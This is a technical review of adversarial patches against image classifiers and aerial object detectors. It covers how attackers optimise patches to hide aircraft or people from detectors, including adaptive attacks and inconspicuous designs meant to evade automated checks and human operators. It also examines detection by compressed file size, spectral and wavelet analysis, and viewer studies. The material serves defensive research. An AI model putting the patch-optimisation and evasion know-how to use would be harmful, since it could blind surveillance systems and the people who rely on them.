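# Detecting adversarial patches by eye, by compressed file size and by frequency analysis

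## What is an adversarial patch, and what could an inspector look for?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image or object and optimised to make a computer-vision model err. Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the idea in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), using a sticker placed on a table beside a banana. The sticker changed the output of an image classifier, which gives a whole picture a single label, from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

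Aerial surveillance drones record far more footage than people can look through, so an object detector (a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence score) scans it first, and a human operator looks only at what the detector has boxed. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, exploited this arrangement in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*. They designed patches to lie on parked aircraft so that the detector would not box the aircraft and the operator would never receive the frame. Most of the patches were colourful, but that hardly matters if nobody looks at the frame. Catching such a patch therefore requires an inspection that does not depend on the detector.

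### A few pixels changed a lot, or all pixels changed a little

Most earlier attacks used a whole-image perturbation, a faint change spread over all pixels. Given a classifier $P(y \mid x)$, an image $x$ and a wrong label $\hat{y}$, the attacker searches for the altered image $\hat{x}$ that maximises $\log P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x})$ subject to $\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, people still see the original picture. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that changes the model's answer but not a human annotator's, and that stays within a small distance of the original in the features the human uses.

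With a patch, the altered image no longer has to stay close to the original. The attacker replaces a small region entirely, using any colours. A person can still recognise an aircraft with a sheet on its wing, but can also see the sheet. The advantage for the attacker is that a patch works outside the computer. *DPatch* (2018) points out that changing every pixel slightly is hardly feasible against a web camera or an autonomous vehicle, whereas anyone can put down a sticker, and the same sticker works in many scenes.

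An adversarial patch leaves a strong trace in one spot, whereas a perturbation spread across the whole image leaves a weak trace everywhere. A tool tuned to detect such perturbations may therefore be no use for finding patches.

### How an attacker optimises a patch

Brown and colleagues define an operator $A(p, x, l, t)$ that takes a patch $p$, applies a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size, and puts the result into image $x$ at location $l$. They then look for the patch that does best on average:

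$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws of image, transformation and location. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the averaging over transformations because earlier adversarial images stopped working when the viewing angle changed. Because the average also covers images, the patch does not depend on a particular background.

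Hiding an object from a detector needs a different score to push on. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked the detector YOLOv2, which attaches to every candidate box an "objectness" score, its estimate that the box contains an object of any kind. Their patch, about 40 cm square and held in front of the body, was meant to drive that score down for people. Adhikari and colleagues took over the loss for aircraft. Written with Brown's operator, it comes to this:

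$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[L_{obj}(A(p,x,l,t))\big] + \alpha L_{nps}(p) + \beta L_{tv}(p)$$

- $L_{obj}$ is the highest objectness score the detector gives anywhere in the patched image.
- $L_{nps}$ is the non-printability score. For each pixel of the patch it takes the distance to the nearest colour a printer can produce, and sums these distances.
- $L_{tv}$ is the total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring pixels.
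- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the attacker sets by trial.

Total variation deserves a closer look, because it bears directly on what an inspector can find. For each pixel, Thys and colleagues take the difference $v$ from the pixel below it and the difference $h$ from the pixel to its right. They combine the two like the short sides of a right-angled triangle and add up the results over the whole patch:

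$$L_{tv}(p) = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

If black is 0 and white is 1, a plain grey patch of 100 × 100 pixels scores zero on the penalty. A patch with a black left half and a white right half scores 100, one unit for each row the edge crosses. A one-pixel checkerboard scores about 14,000. The penalty therefore pushes the optimiser away from speckle and towards broad areas of colour, and fine detail survives only where it lowered the objectness score enough to outweigh the penalty it added.

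The attacker chooses how much weight to give smoothness. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, settled on a weight of 2.5 because the patch then looked less unnatural and still worked well. However, *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) notes that patches made in this conventional way still stand out.

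Adhikari and colleagues optimise the patch in a loop, starting from random pixels. They scale and rotate the current patch, add noise, change its contrast and paste it onto every aircraft in a batch of images. They then run the detector, compute the loss and work backwards through the network to find how each patch pixel affected it. The loop changes only the patch and leaves the detector's weights fixed. Two hundred passes over 2,200 image tiles took about 30 hours on one graphics card. Because an aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, they rotated the patch through the full 360 degrees, and the finished patterns were mostly circular.

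### Pasted into a file, or printed and photographed

All of that happens in software, and an experimenter can test the patch there too, by pasting it into images and measuring how much it impairs detection. Adhikari and colleagues did this and put no printed patch on a real aircraft. A real attacker would usually have to print the patch. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concede one realistic digital attack, altering images as they pass from one service to another, but consider it the less likely threat.

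The difference between a patch pasted into an image and one photographed in the scene matters for any check that works on the file. In a pasted image, the background has passed through a lens, a sensor and probably the camera's compression, while the patch has come straight from the optimiser and can have a perfectly sharp border. A check can look for that mismatch, for instance through recompression error, which is the change in pixels when an image is saved again with a lossy method such as JPEG. If the patch is a sheet of paper on the tarmac, the camera records and compresses both together, so the mismatch disappears and a check can look only for the patch's pattern.

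An adversarial patch can lose much of its designed detail and colour when it is printed and photographed. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) consider a decal two metres wide, designed as a grid of 256 × 256 colour cells and viewed from an altitude at which one image pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground. The whole decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image, so each pixel spans about seven cells and the sensor averages out any finer detail. When they printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the average colour strength fell from 60.1 to 32.7 on a standard scale.

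The evidence is mixed on whether printed patches still fool detectors from the air. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet, with printed patches on it or on the ground nearby, and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. But the test conditions were unfavourable to the patches. One digital patch corresponded to a square 48 metres on a side at the resolution of the satellite images used to design it, and they printed it at 1.2 metres. They trained only one patch with random changes of size, and in a purely digital trial, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size was enough to cancel its effect.

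Woo and Lee had more success with roof patches of roughly 1.2 by 0.8 metres. From about 40 metres up, the detector's average objectness score for the car fell to between 20% and 34% of its value without the patch. From 60 metres, the range was 21% to 75%. Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and detected no effect, but their sample was too small to rule out the 12% success rate their simulation had predicted. Printed patches can work from overhead, but they are less reliable than pasted ones and leave less detail in the photograph for an inspector to find, so results for pasted patches may not apply to them.

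### Ways of measuring detail

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness or colour varies across an image. It is low for a runway that slowly brightens from one end to the other and high for gravel.

The two-dimensional Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, stripes of every spacing and direction, and gives the strength of each. For a greyscale image $I$ of $M \times N$ pixels,

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um/M + vn/N)}$$

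where $u$ and $v$ count how many cycles of the wave fit along each side of the image. A picture of eight smooth, evenly spaced stripes gives a strong response at frequency 8, at the mean brightness, and nowhere else. The squared magnitude $|F(u,v)|^2$ is the power spectrum, the energy the image holds at each spatial frequency. Researchers commonly average it over all directions, as in *Temporal Statistics of Natural Image Sequences*, which leaves a single curve $P(f)$ of power against frequency. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives a homely example: an image with large structures like tree trunks but little leaf detail has its power concentrated at low frequencies.

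Photographs of natural scenes have curves of much the same shape. Power falls off roughly as

$$P(f) \approx \frac{A}{f^{\alpha}}$$

with $A$ set by the overall contrast and $\alpha$ near 2, according to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012). With $\alpha = 2$, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. Plotted with both axes logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line, and $\alpha$ is the steepness of its descent. A shallower line means more fine detail. This regularity is the basis for every spectral check: if ordinary photographs follow a line and a patch adds fine detail, the line should bend or flatten.

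The slope of the line varies from one photograph to another. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives a typical range of 0.8 to 1.5, with a peak at 1.2, for amplitude, which is the square root of power. The slopes for power are twice as large, 1.6 to 3.0, so a tenfold rise in frequency can normally reduce power by anything from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. An inspector of airfields would also want to measure the typical slope for airfield images, since scenes of trees and rocks may be a poor guide to concrete and hangars.

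Another drawback of the Fourier transform here is that its power spectrum discards position. A wavelet transform keeps it by splitting an image into sub-bands, each holding the detail at one scale and its location. The simplest version takes pixels in pairs and records their average and half their difference. For a row of four pixels, 200, 200, 40 and 200, the half-differences are 0 and −80, so the detail is in the second pair. Repeating the step on the averages gives the detail at the next coarser scale.

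Entropy measures how unpredictable the pixel values are. If $q_k$ is the share of pixels at brightness level $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log_2 q_k$$

Local entropy is the entropy of the brightness values within a small window. It is 0 bits for a uniformly grey window and 8 bits for one that uses all 256 brightness levels equally often. Entropy ignores how pixels are arranged, so a window of half black and half white pixels has an entropy of 1 bit whether they form two neat halves or a random scatter. Lossless compression, as in PNG, keeps every pixel exactly recoverable, and the resulting file size does depend on arrangement. The neat halves take up very little space and the scatter takes up much more. Entropy and file size are therefore related, but they can give different results for the same patch.

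### Scoring the checks and the attacks

A check can miss patched images or flag clean ones, so measuring its accuracy takes two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of patched images that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. A check that flags 90 of 100 patched frames and 30 of 1,000 clean ones has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates. Over an airfield where almost every frame is clean, the operator's workload depends largely on the false-positive rate.

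Precision is the share of an object detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Average precision, or AP, summarises precision across all levels of recall as the confidence threshold varies. In AP@0.5, a predicted box counts as right if the area it shares with the true box is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. A successful attack lowers AP, and a successful defence restores it.

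Adhikari and colleagues measured the effect of their attack in average precision (AP) and compared each patch with a patch of random noise of the same size. Any patch hides part of the aircraft, and the noise patch shows how much of the drop in AP comes just from covering it.

| Patch | Share of the aircraft's bounding box | AP with noise patch | AP with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
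| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The small patch stands out because noise of the same size barely affected the detector. Throughout the table, the "true" boxes were the detector's own output on the unpatched images. The unpatched score is therefore 100% by construction, and the figures measure how much the patch changed the detector's output, not how accurate the detector was.

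All these numbers depend on what the attacker knows, and a check faces an easier test when the attacker doesn't know about it. An adaptive attack is optimised with knowledge of the check it has to pass, typically by adding a term to the loss that grows whenever the check would raise an alarm. Adhikari and colleagues tried something close to this by penalising colourfulness, in the hope of making the small patch harder for automatic defences and the human eye to spot. The resulting patch lowered AP much less than the colourful one had. They measured how much the penalty weakened the attack, but not whether a viewer or a check would then have missed the patch.

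### Four kinds of inspection

The oldest method is to have a person look. In the surveillance case, this means changing the workflow so that the operator sees frames in which the detector found nothing. Brown and colleagues remark that even people who notice a patch may not understand its purpose and may take it for art.

Checking compressed file size takes less computation than almost any other automatic check. The inspector saves the frame losslessly and compares its file size with that of similar frames, because an intricate pattern should take more space to store than the concrete it covers. In a related check, the inspector saves the frame again as a JPEG and examines the recompression error.

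A spectral check on the whole frame computes $P(f)$ and tests whether the slope, or the share of power at high frequencies, falls outside the usual range. Like file size, it gives one number or verdict for the entire image, so the patch has to shift that number by more than it normally varies between scenes. That looks unlikely for the small patch, which measures 10 by 10 pixels on an aircraft 100 pixels across. The image tiles in the aircraft study measured 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the patch covers about one pixel in ten thousand.

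A local check scores each window of the image for entropy, wavelet energy or a similar quantity, so it can point to the suspect region. Adhikari and colleagues mention two early local methods, one that finds patches by the steepness of local brightness changes and smooths them, and another that finds them by entropy and masks them. When a window falls on the patch, the rest of the airfield no longer affects the score, but checking many windows creates many more chances for error. A tile of that size contains 1,024 separate windows of 32 by 32 pixels, so a check that misjudges one clean window in a thousand will raise about one false alarm per clean tile.

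## Why would a patch contain more fine detail than its surroundings?

Checks based on file size, entropy or spatial frequency depend on the patch being more detailed than the aircraft and tarmac around it. Attackers gain nothing from making a patch conspicuous, and the total-variation penalty discourages fine detail, but some appears anyway because of how they optimise the patch and what the target network responds to. A pasted patch also has a sharp border, which adds high frequencies. It is useful to distinguish these causes because a camera removes much more of the detail produced by one than by another.

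### Optimising every pixel separately

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack, which starts from noise and adjusts each pixel of the patch separately. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch of 300 × 300 pixels has 270,000 values to adjust.

At each step the attacker computes a gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would lower the objectness score. Lowering that score does not require neighbouring pixels to have similar colours, so if it falls when one pixel gets lighter and the next gets darker, the optimiser makes both changes. By contrast, a person painting a registration number or a stripe on an aircraft fills large areas with one colour.

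Fine detail can also be left over from the random noise the patch started as. Where a pixel barely affects the detector's output, the gradient is close to zero, and the pixel stays near its random starting value unless the total-variation penalty pulls it towards its neighbours. An attacker who gives that penalty little weight therefore leaves more of the original noise in the finished patch.

Randomly resizing the patch during optimisation discourages fine detail. When the software shrinks the patch, neighbouring pixels merge, so a detail that works only at full size contributes little to the average score. The finished patch is seldom pure speckle. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) note that these attacks produce fairly large blocks of colour, and they therefore doubt that a denoising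 filter could remove them.

Most makers of naturalistic patches use an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjust those numbers instead of the pixels. Changing a number changes many pixels together, so the optimiser cannot easily darken a single one. Any fine detail in the patch has to be something the generator can produce, such as fur.

### What the network responds to

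The gradient leads an attacker towards fine detail only if the network reacts to fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after removing everything except the high spatial frequencies, which carry the fine detail. The filtered images were nearly invisible to a person, but the networks still classified more than half of them correctly, compared with 76% for a network given the full images.

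The same researchers mapped which frequencies disturb a network by adding a wave pattern of a single frequency and direction to every test image and recording the error rate. They repeated this for other frequencies, keeping the overall strength of the pattern the same. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An attacker can therefore cause a lot of error with a small amount of medium or fine pattern, and the gradient will often point toward such patterns.

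Many researchers have explained this sensitivity by saying that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, recognise things by surface texture more than by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes that explanation. Its experiments suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much the networks' performance fell. Networks for everyday photographs depended mainly on local shape. However, the suppression was incomplete and some of the filters used for it added artefacts, so the experiments did not fully separate the effects of the three features.

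Remote-sensing networks in the same study, however, were strongly sensitive to texture. Remote sensing covers aerial and satellite images, so the older explanation may still be right for aircraft detectors. Under either explanation, an inspector would look for much the same thing, because small contours need medium and high frequencies just as texture does.

This does not mean that attacks consist only of fine detail. Researchers used to assume that adversarial perturbations lay mainly in the high frequencies, and several proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it removes high-frequency content. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption for whole-image perturbations. They attacked every test image, subtracted the clean version from each successfully attacked one, and averaged the Fourier spectra of the differences.

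For a normally trained network, the perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies, so they had far more fine detail than a photograph, along with plenty of coarse pattern. For a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images to resist them, the perturbations shifted to lower frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of ordinary images. Yin and colleagues warned that such statistics always depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation, and that overlooking this had led to many false claims of detection.

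The type of network also matters. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, heavily blurred attacked images and then gradually restored the finer detail. With convolutional networks, accuracy rose to around 40% because the images became easier to recognise, then fell to zero as the finer part of the perturbation returned. At low frequencies alone, accuracy was nearly the same on attacked and clean images. With vision transformers, which divide an image into tiles and relate every tile to the others, accuracy on attacked images was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower when the images contained only low and middle frequencies.

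Both sets of experiments used whole-image perturbations, so they are only indirect evidence about patches. They suggest that coarse shapes could account for more of a patch's effect when it is aimed at a transformer or an adversarially trained detector. A check tuned on patches made for an ordinary convolutional detector may therefore not work on patches made for these other models.

### The sharp border

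Even a patch with no pattern has some high-frequency content, because its brightness changes abruptly at the edge. Consider a plain square with sides of $a$ pixels on a plain background, brighter than the background by $c$. Let $f_x$ and $f_y$ be the horizontal and vertical frequencies in cycles per pixel. The difference from the background is $c$ inside the square and zero outside, so the Fourier transform is a horizontal integral multiplied by a vertical one:

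$$F(f_x,f_y) = c\int_{-a/2}^{a/2} e^{-2\pi i f_x x}\,dx \int_{-a/2}^{a/2} e^{-2\pi i f_y y}\,dy = c\,\frac{\sin(\pi a f_x)}{\pi f_x}\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi a f_y)}{\pi f_y}$$

With the usual shorthand $\operatorname{sinc}(t) = \sin(\pi t)/(\pi t)$, the power spectrum is

$$|F(f_x,f_y)|^2 = c^2 a^4\, \operatorname{sinc}^2(a f_x)\, \operatorname{sinc}^2(a f_y)$$

On the horizontal axis $f_y$ is zero and the second sinc equals 1, which leaves

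$$|F(f_x,0)|^2 = \frac{c^2a^2\sin^2(\pi a f_x)}{\pi^2 f_x^2} \approx \frac{c^2a^2}{2\pi^2 f_x^2}$$

The approximation replaces the rippling $\sin^2$ by its average of one half, so power falls as $1/f^2$ along the horizontal and vertical axes. On the diagonals both factors shrink, so power falls faster, as $1/f^4$, and the spectrum forms a bright cross. For a square 40 pixels wide, waves 10 pixels long have roughly fifty times as much power along the axes as along the diagonals.

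The power of a natural photograph also falls as roughly $1/f^2$, so along the arms of the cross, the ratio of the border's power to that of the rest of the image stays about the same from coarse to fine detail. The direction-averaged curve $P(f)$ is even less helpful, because the arms keep the same width while the circle over which the inspector averages grows with frequency. The border's contribution to the curve therefore falls as $1/f^3$, which is at the steep end of the range for ordinary photographs.

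A cross in the frequency spectrum is also weak evidence of a patch. Hangar roofs and runway markings produce similar streaks because they have long straight edges. The discrete Fourier transform also adds a cross to the spectrum of almost any photograph, because it treats the picture as a repeating tile and the opposite edges seldom match.

Speckle inside the patch has a very different spectrum. If the pixel values vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected power is

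$$\mathbb{E}\,|F(f_x,f_y)|^2 = \sigma^2 a^2$$

at every frequency above zero. This flat spectrum does not fade towards the fine end, where the power of the surrounding photograph does.

For example, take a patch of 40 × 40 random greys, spread evenly between black (0) and white (1), on a black background. Its average brightness gives the border a contrast of 0.5, and $\sigma$ is 0.29. Averaged over all directions, the border contributes about twenty times as much power as the speckle at a wavelength of 20 pixels, but only about a fifth as much at 4 pixels. Measurements of only the finest detail therefore mostly reflect what is inside the patch, provided the speckle has reached the image intact.

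### Measurements on optimised patches

Zhang and colleagues measured how much detail optimised patches contain at each scale. They made five patches with AdvPatch, the attack Thys and colleagues introduced to hide people, each from a different random start. They also made five patterns with AdvTexture, an attack that covers a whole garment. Both attacks targeted Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. For comparison, they took 16 random crops from INRIA Person, a collection of photographs of people.

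They split each image into six wavelet sub-bands, from D1, which compares neighbouring pixels, to D6, which compares neighbouring blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. At each level they averaged the absolute size of the horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences.

From D1 to D5, both kinds of adversarial pattern had significantly higher amplitudes than the ordinary crops. At D6, the amplitudes of AdvPatch and the ordinary crops were comparable. The border and the camera cannot have caused the higher amplitudes, because Zhang and colleagues decomposed the patch designs before anyone had pasted or printed them.

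The patches probably contained strong medium-sized shapes as well as speckle, because their amplitudes were still higher than those of the ordinary crops at D5. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the amplitudes at level $i$ by $10/2^i$ to make the chart easier to read. On that scale, an image whose power falls as $1/f^2$ has about the same amplitude at every level, while the amplitude of pure speckle halves from one level to the next, falling to a sixteenth of its D1 value by D5.

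According to Zhang and colleagues, the pattern has to be this strong because the attacker has only a small rectangle with which to outweigh the normal features of the person around it. High contrast raises the amplitude at every scale, so part of the excess at D1 may come from strong colours meeting at sharp edges.

They then repeated the measurement with an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN as the target. This time AdvPatch had a higher amplitude than the ordinary crops at every level, including D6. An attacker has to make larger changes to fool a detector trained to resist small ones. The extra amplitude at the coarse end also fits Yin and colleagues' earlier finding that adversarial training moves attacks towards lower frequencies.

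To support their explanation, Zhang and colleagues prove that if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, no wavelet coefficient at level $i$ changes by more than $2^i\varepsilon$. They infer that an attacker who keeps the wavelet amplitudes low can make only small pixel changes, of the kind that adversarial training covers. This does not follow from the proof, because a plain white square has no wavelet detail in its interior, however much it differs from what it covers. The measured amplitudes do not depend on this argument.

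Sixteen random crops are a small sample of ordinary images, and their average can hide how much they vary. Some crops from street photographs will show a blank wall and others a hedge or a patterned shirt. A check has to distinguish patches from the most detailed ordinary surfaces, which is harder than finding a difference between two averages. The comparison also included no images of airfields.

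Findings by Zheng and colleagues at first seem to contradict these results. They tested a common explanation for why naturalistic patches get past many defences, which is that these patches have less conspicuous high frequencies. They compared three ordinary attacks, including AdvPatch, with two naturalistic ones, a dog from one image generator and a Pomeranian from another, and found little difference in high-frequency components between the two groups. In the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), they repeat the comparison for patches aimed at three different detectors.

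The two results are compatible, because Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary patches with crops of photographs, while Zheng and colleagues compared them with naturalistic patches. Both kinds of patch could have more fine detail than a typical photograph. A natural-looking picture can still contain a lot of fine detail, such as a Pomeranian's fur.

The charts also measure different things. Zhang and colleagues' charts give an amplitude for each scale. Zheng and colleagues plotted histograms showing the share of Fourier components at each log magnitude. Their charts have the labels "High Frequency" and "Low Frequency", presumably because fine-detail components are usually the weak ones. But a histogram of magnitudes does not show each component's frequency. Swapping the strengths of the coarse and fine components would make the image look completely different but leave the histogram unchanged.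 Similar histograms are therefore weak evidence of similar amounts of fine detail.

Zheng and colleagues write that, compared to background features, the high-frequency components of the patches "are more similar and difficult to distinguish", which could still conflict with the wavelet results. The remark could mean that the patches resemble each other more than they resemble the background, which would not be a conflict. But if it means that the patches are hard to tell from the background, it contradicts Zhang and colleagues. The wavelet amplitudes are better evidence on that question because they separate the scales.

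Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that naturalistic patches differ from the examples used to train the defences. They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which uses a neural network's features to score how different two sets of images are. For patches aimed at Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary attacks were 57 to 75 apart, while each naturalistic attack was at least 138 from every other attack. The naturalistic patches were also further from the clean images (156 and 159) than the ordinary patches were (91 to 127). The pattern was less clear for the detector YOLOv2, where one ordinary attack was also an outlier.

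### What a camera leaves of the detail

All of these measurements are of patches at their design resolution. Suppose an attacker prints a 300 × 300 pixel patch, and it fills 40 × 40 pixels of the photograph. Each pixel in the photograph then covers 7.5 × 7.5 pixels of the patch, or about 56, and its value is roughly their average.

If the printed pixels vary independently, averaging 56 of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of 56, about 7.5. The random greys from the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.29, which falls to 0.04. The remaining speckle still has a flat spectrum, but its power is 56 times lower. The border keeps its contrast because averaging does not change the difference in mean brightness between the patch and the background. For waves 4 pixels long, the speckle had five times as much power as the border before averaging, but afterwards the border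 has about eleven times as much as the speckle. Averaging therefore weakens the speckle, the clearest spectral sign of a patch, much more than it weakens the border, which is an ambiguous sign. A real lens also softens the border somewhat.

Regular patterns fare better if they are coarse enough. A photograph needs at least two pixels for each cycle of a wave, so it cannot resolve stripes that repeat more often than every 15 printed pixels. If a photographed pixel is a plain average over a width of 7.5 printed pixels, stripes with period $p$ keep a fraction $|\operatorname{sinc}(7.5/p)|$ of their contrast:

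| Period on the print (pixels) | Period in the photograph (pixels) | Contrast kept |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 97% |
| 30 | 4 | 90% |
| 15 | 2 | at most 64% |
| 10 | 4 (a false pattern) | 30% |

The last row shows aliasing. The photograph has too few pixels to record the true stripes, so they appear as a fainter and coarser pattern that is not on the print. A check might still respond to this pattern, but the pattern's scale would be a poor guide to that of the printed stripes.

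The loss of fine detail affects the attack as well as the inspection. In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022) shrank patches of 950 × 950 pixels to fit people of different sizes. They note that the usual shrinking method acts as a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. A conventional patch hid 97% of the people who took up most of the image height, but only 83% of those who took up less than 30% of it. Without a patch, the detector missed about a fifth of people in both groups. When Lei and colleagues steered the early part of the optimisation towards frequencies that survive shrinking, the patch hid 87% of the people who appeared small.

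Zheng and colleagues saw a similar decline when they photographed printed patches with a phone. The detector's average precision for people rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased to nine metres. Loss of detail is a likely reason, though distance also makes the person smaller and changes the rest of the image.

A detector often receives a shrunken copy of the photograph, so an inspector who works from the original file may have detail that the detector never received. The pattern that fooled the detector must have survived the shrinking and should therefore also be present in the original, where it covers more pixels.

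Zhang and colleagues note that the same pattern can fall in different wavelet sub-bands depending on its distance from the camera, so distance also affects which sub-bands a check has to examine. If the distance doubles, the pattern shrinks by half and moves one level finer, for instance from D4 to D3, and any detail that was in D1 is largely lost. The small patch in the aircraft study was only 10 pixels wide, which is wide enough for D1, D2 and D3. A single comparison at D4 spans 16 pixels, so it would mix the patch with the aircraft around it.

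## Can people spot a patch, and would trained operators do better?

People who know to look for adversarial patches find most ordinary ones in pictures on a screen, but far fewer of those that an attacker has blended into the scene. It is unclear whether trained operators would do better. A limited literature search found no controlled test of operators on adversarial patches, and the evidence about them is indirect, mainly from radiologists reading tampered scans and people searching for rare objects.

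### Viewers who knew that patches were there

In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) tried to make patches that people would overlook. They trained an image generator on a single photograph so that the patch took on its colours and textures. They then placed the patch on the area that most influenced the classifier's output. Their patches measured 40 × 40 pixels in a 299 × 299 picture, slightly under 2% of the area.

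The viewer study used 100 images in five sets of 20. Half of the images carried the researchers' own patch. The others carried Brown and colleagues' patch (labelled the "Google patch"), a patch from PS-GAN (an earlier attempt at realistic-looking patches), or no patch. Each participant chose one set and marked every image in which they noticed a synthetic patch. The researchers received 102 anonymous answer sheets over the internet, or about 2,000 judgements if everyone finished their set. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020) had already published the same results in a two-page abstract, *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, so the two papers count as one study.

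Participants marked 93.63% of the images with the Google patch and 89.90% of those with a PS-GAN patch, so the attempt to make PS-GAN patches realistic made little difference. They marked 36.96% of the images with Bai and colleagues' own patch and 12.15% of the untouched images. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that their patches can evade human observation is too strong, because participants marked images with these patches three times as often as untouched images. Still, participants missed nearly two-thirds of the patches even though they were looking for them.

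### Sensitivity and suspicion

The 12.15% matters because a viewer could find every patch by marking every image. Psychologists use the sensitivity index $d'$ ("d-prime") to measure how well people distinguish two kinds of image, separately from how readily they mark images.

The usual model supposes that each image gives the viewer some impression of oddness. These impressions vary from image to image along a bell curve. The curve for patched images has the same width as the curve for clean ones, but lies further up the scale. The viewer marks any image that seems odder than some personal threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

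$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the true-positive rate, $F$ is the false-positive rate, and $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For instance, $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. For the Google patch this gives

$$d' = z(0.9363) - z(0.1215) \approx 1.52 + 1.17 \approx 2.7$$

and for Bai and colleagues' patch

$$d' = z(0.3696) - z(0.1215) \approx -0.33 + 1.17 \approx 0.8$$

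A viewer who cannot tell patched images from clean ones has a $d'$ of zero, whatever their threshold. The model also predicts how the same viewers would do at other tasks:

| Patch | $d'$ | Correct choices between a patched and a clean image | Patched images found if viewers flag only 1% of clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google patch | 2.7 | 97% | 64% |
| PS-GAN | 2.4 | 96% | 55% |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.8 | 72% | 7% |

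The last column is closer to surveillance work, where querying one clean frame in eight would be impractical. At that stricter threshold, viewers would find most of the Google patches but hardly any of the blended ones. These predictions are less certain than the $d'$ values because they assume that the bell curves remain accurate far from the threshold viewers used.

The $d'$ values are approximate because the published rates combine all viewers' answers. Suppose two people both have a $d'$ of 2, but one is suspicious and the other is cautious. The suspicious one flags 98% of patched images and 50% of clean ones, and the cautious one flags 50% and 2%. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a $d'$ of only 1.3. If Bai and colleagues' viewers differed much in their thresholds, the pooled figures understate how well a typical viewer could spot patches.

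Another weakness is that Bai and colleagues do not report the number of untouched images. The $d'$ for their patch would be 1.1 if the true false-positive rate were 8%, and 0.6 if the rate were 18%. In either case, the large gap between their patch and the Google patch would remain.

### Looking natural and going unnoticed

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) instead asked viewers whether images looked natural. Their attack, AdvCam, repaints a chosen region in the style of a reference picture, so that the adversarial pattern can pass for stains or a worn surface. They collected 1,953 judgements from 130 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw one image at a time and chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic".

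Participants judged images with AdvCam natural 80.7% of the time, compared with 19.0% for images with Brown and colleagues' patch. A third group of images had a faint perturbation over the main object that changed no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels, and participants judged these natural 77.3% of the time. Duan and colleagues call Brown and colleagues' patch AdvPatch, a name that other researchers use for Thys and colleagues' attack on person detectors.

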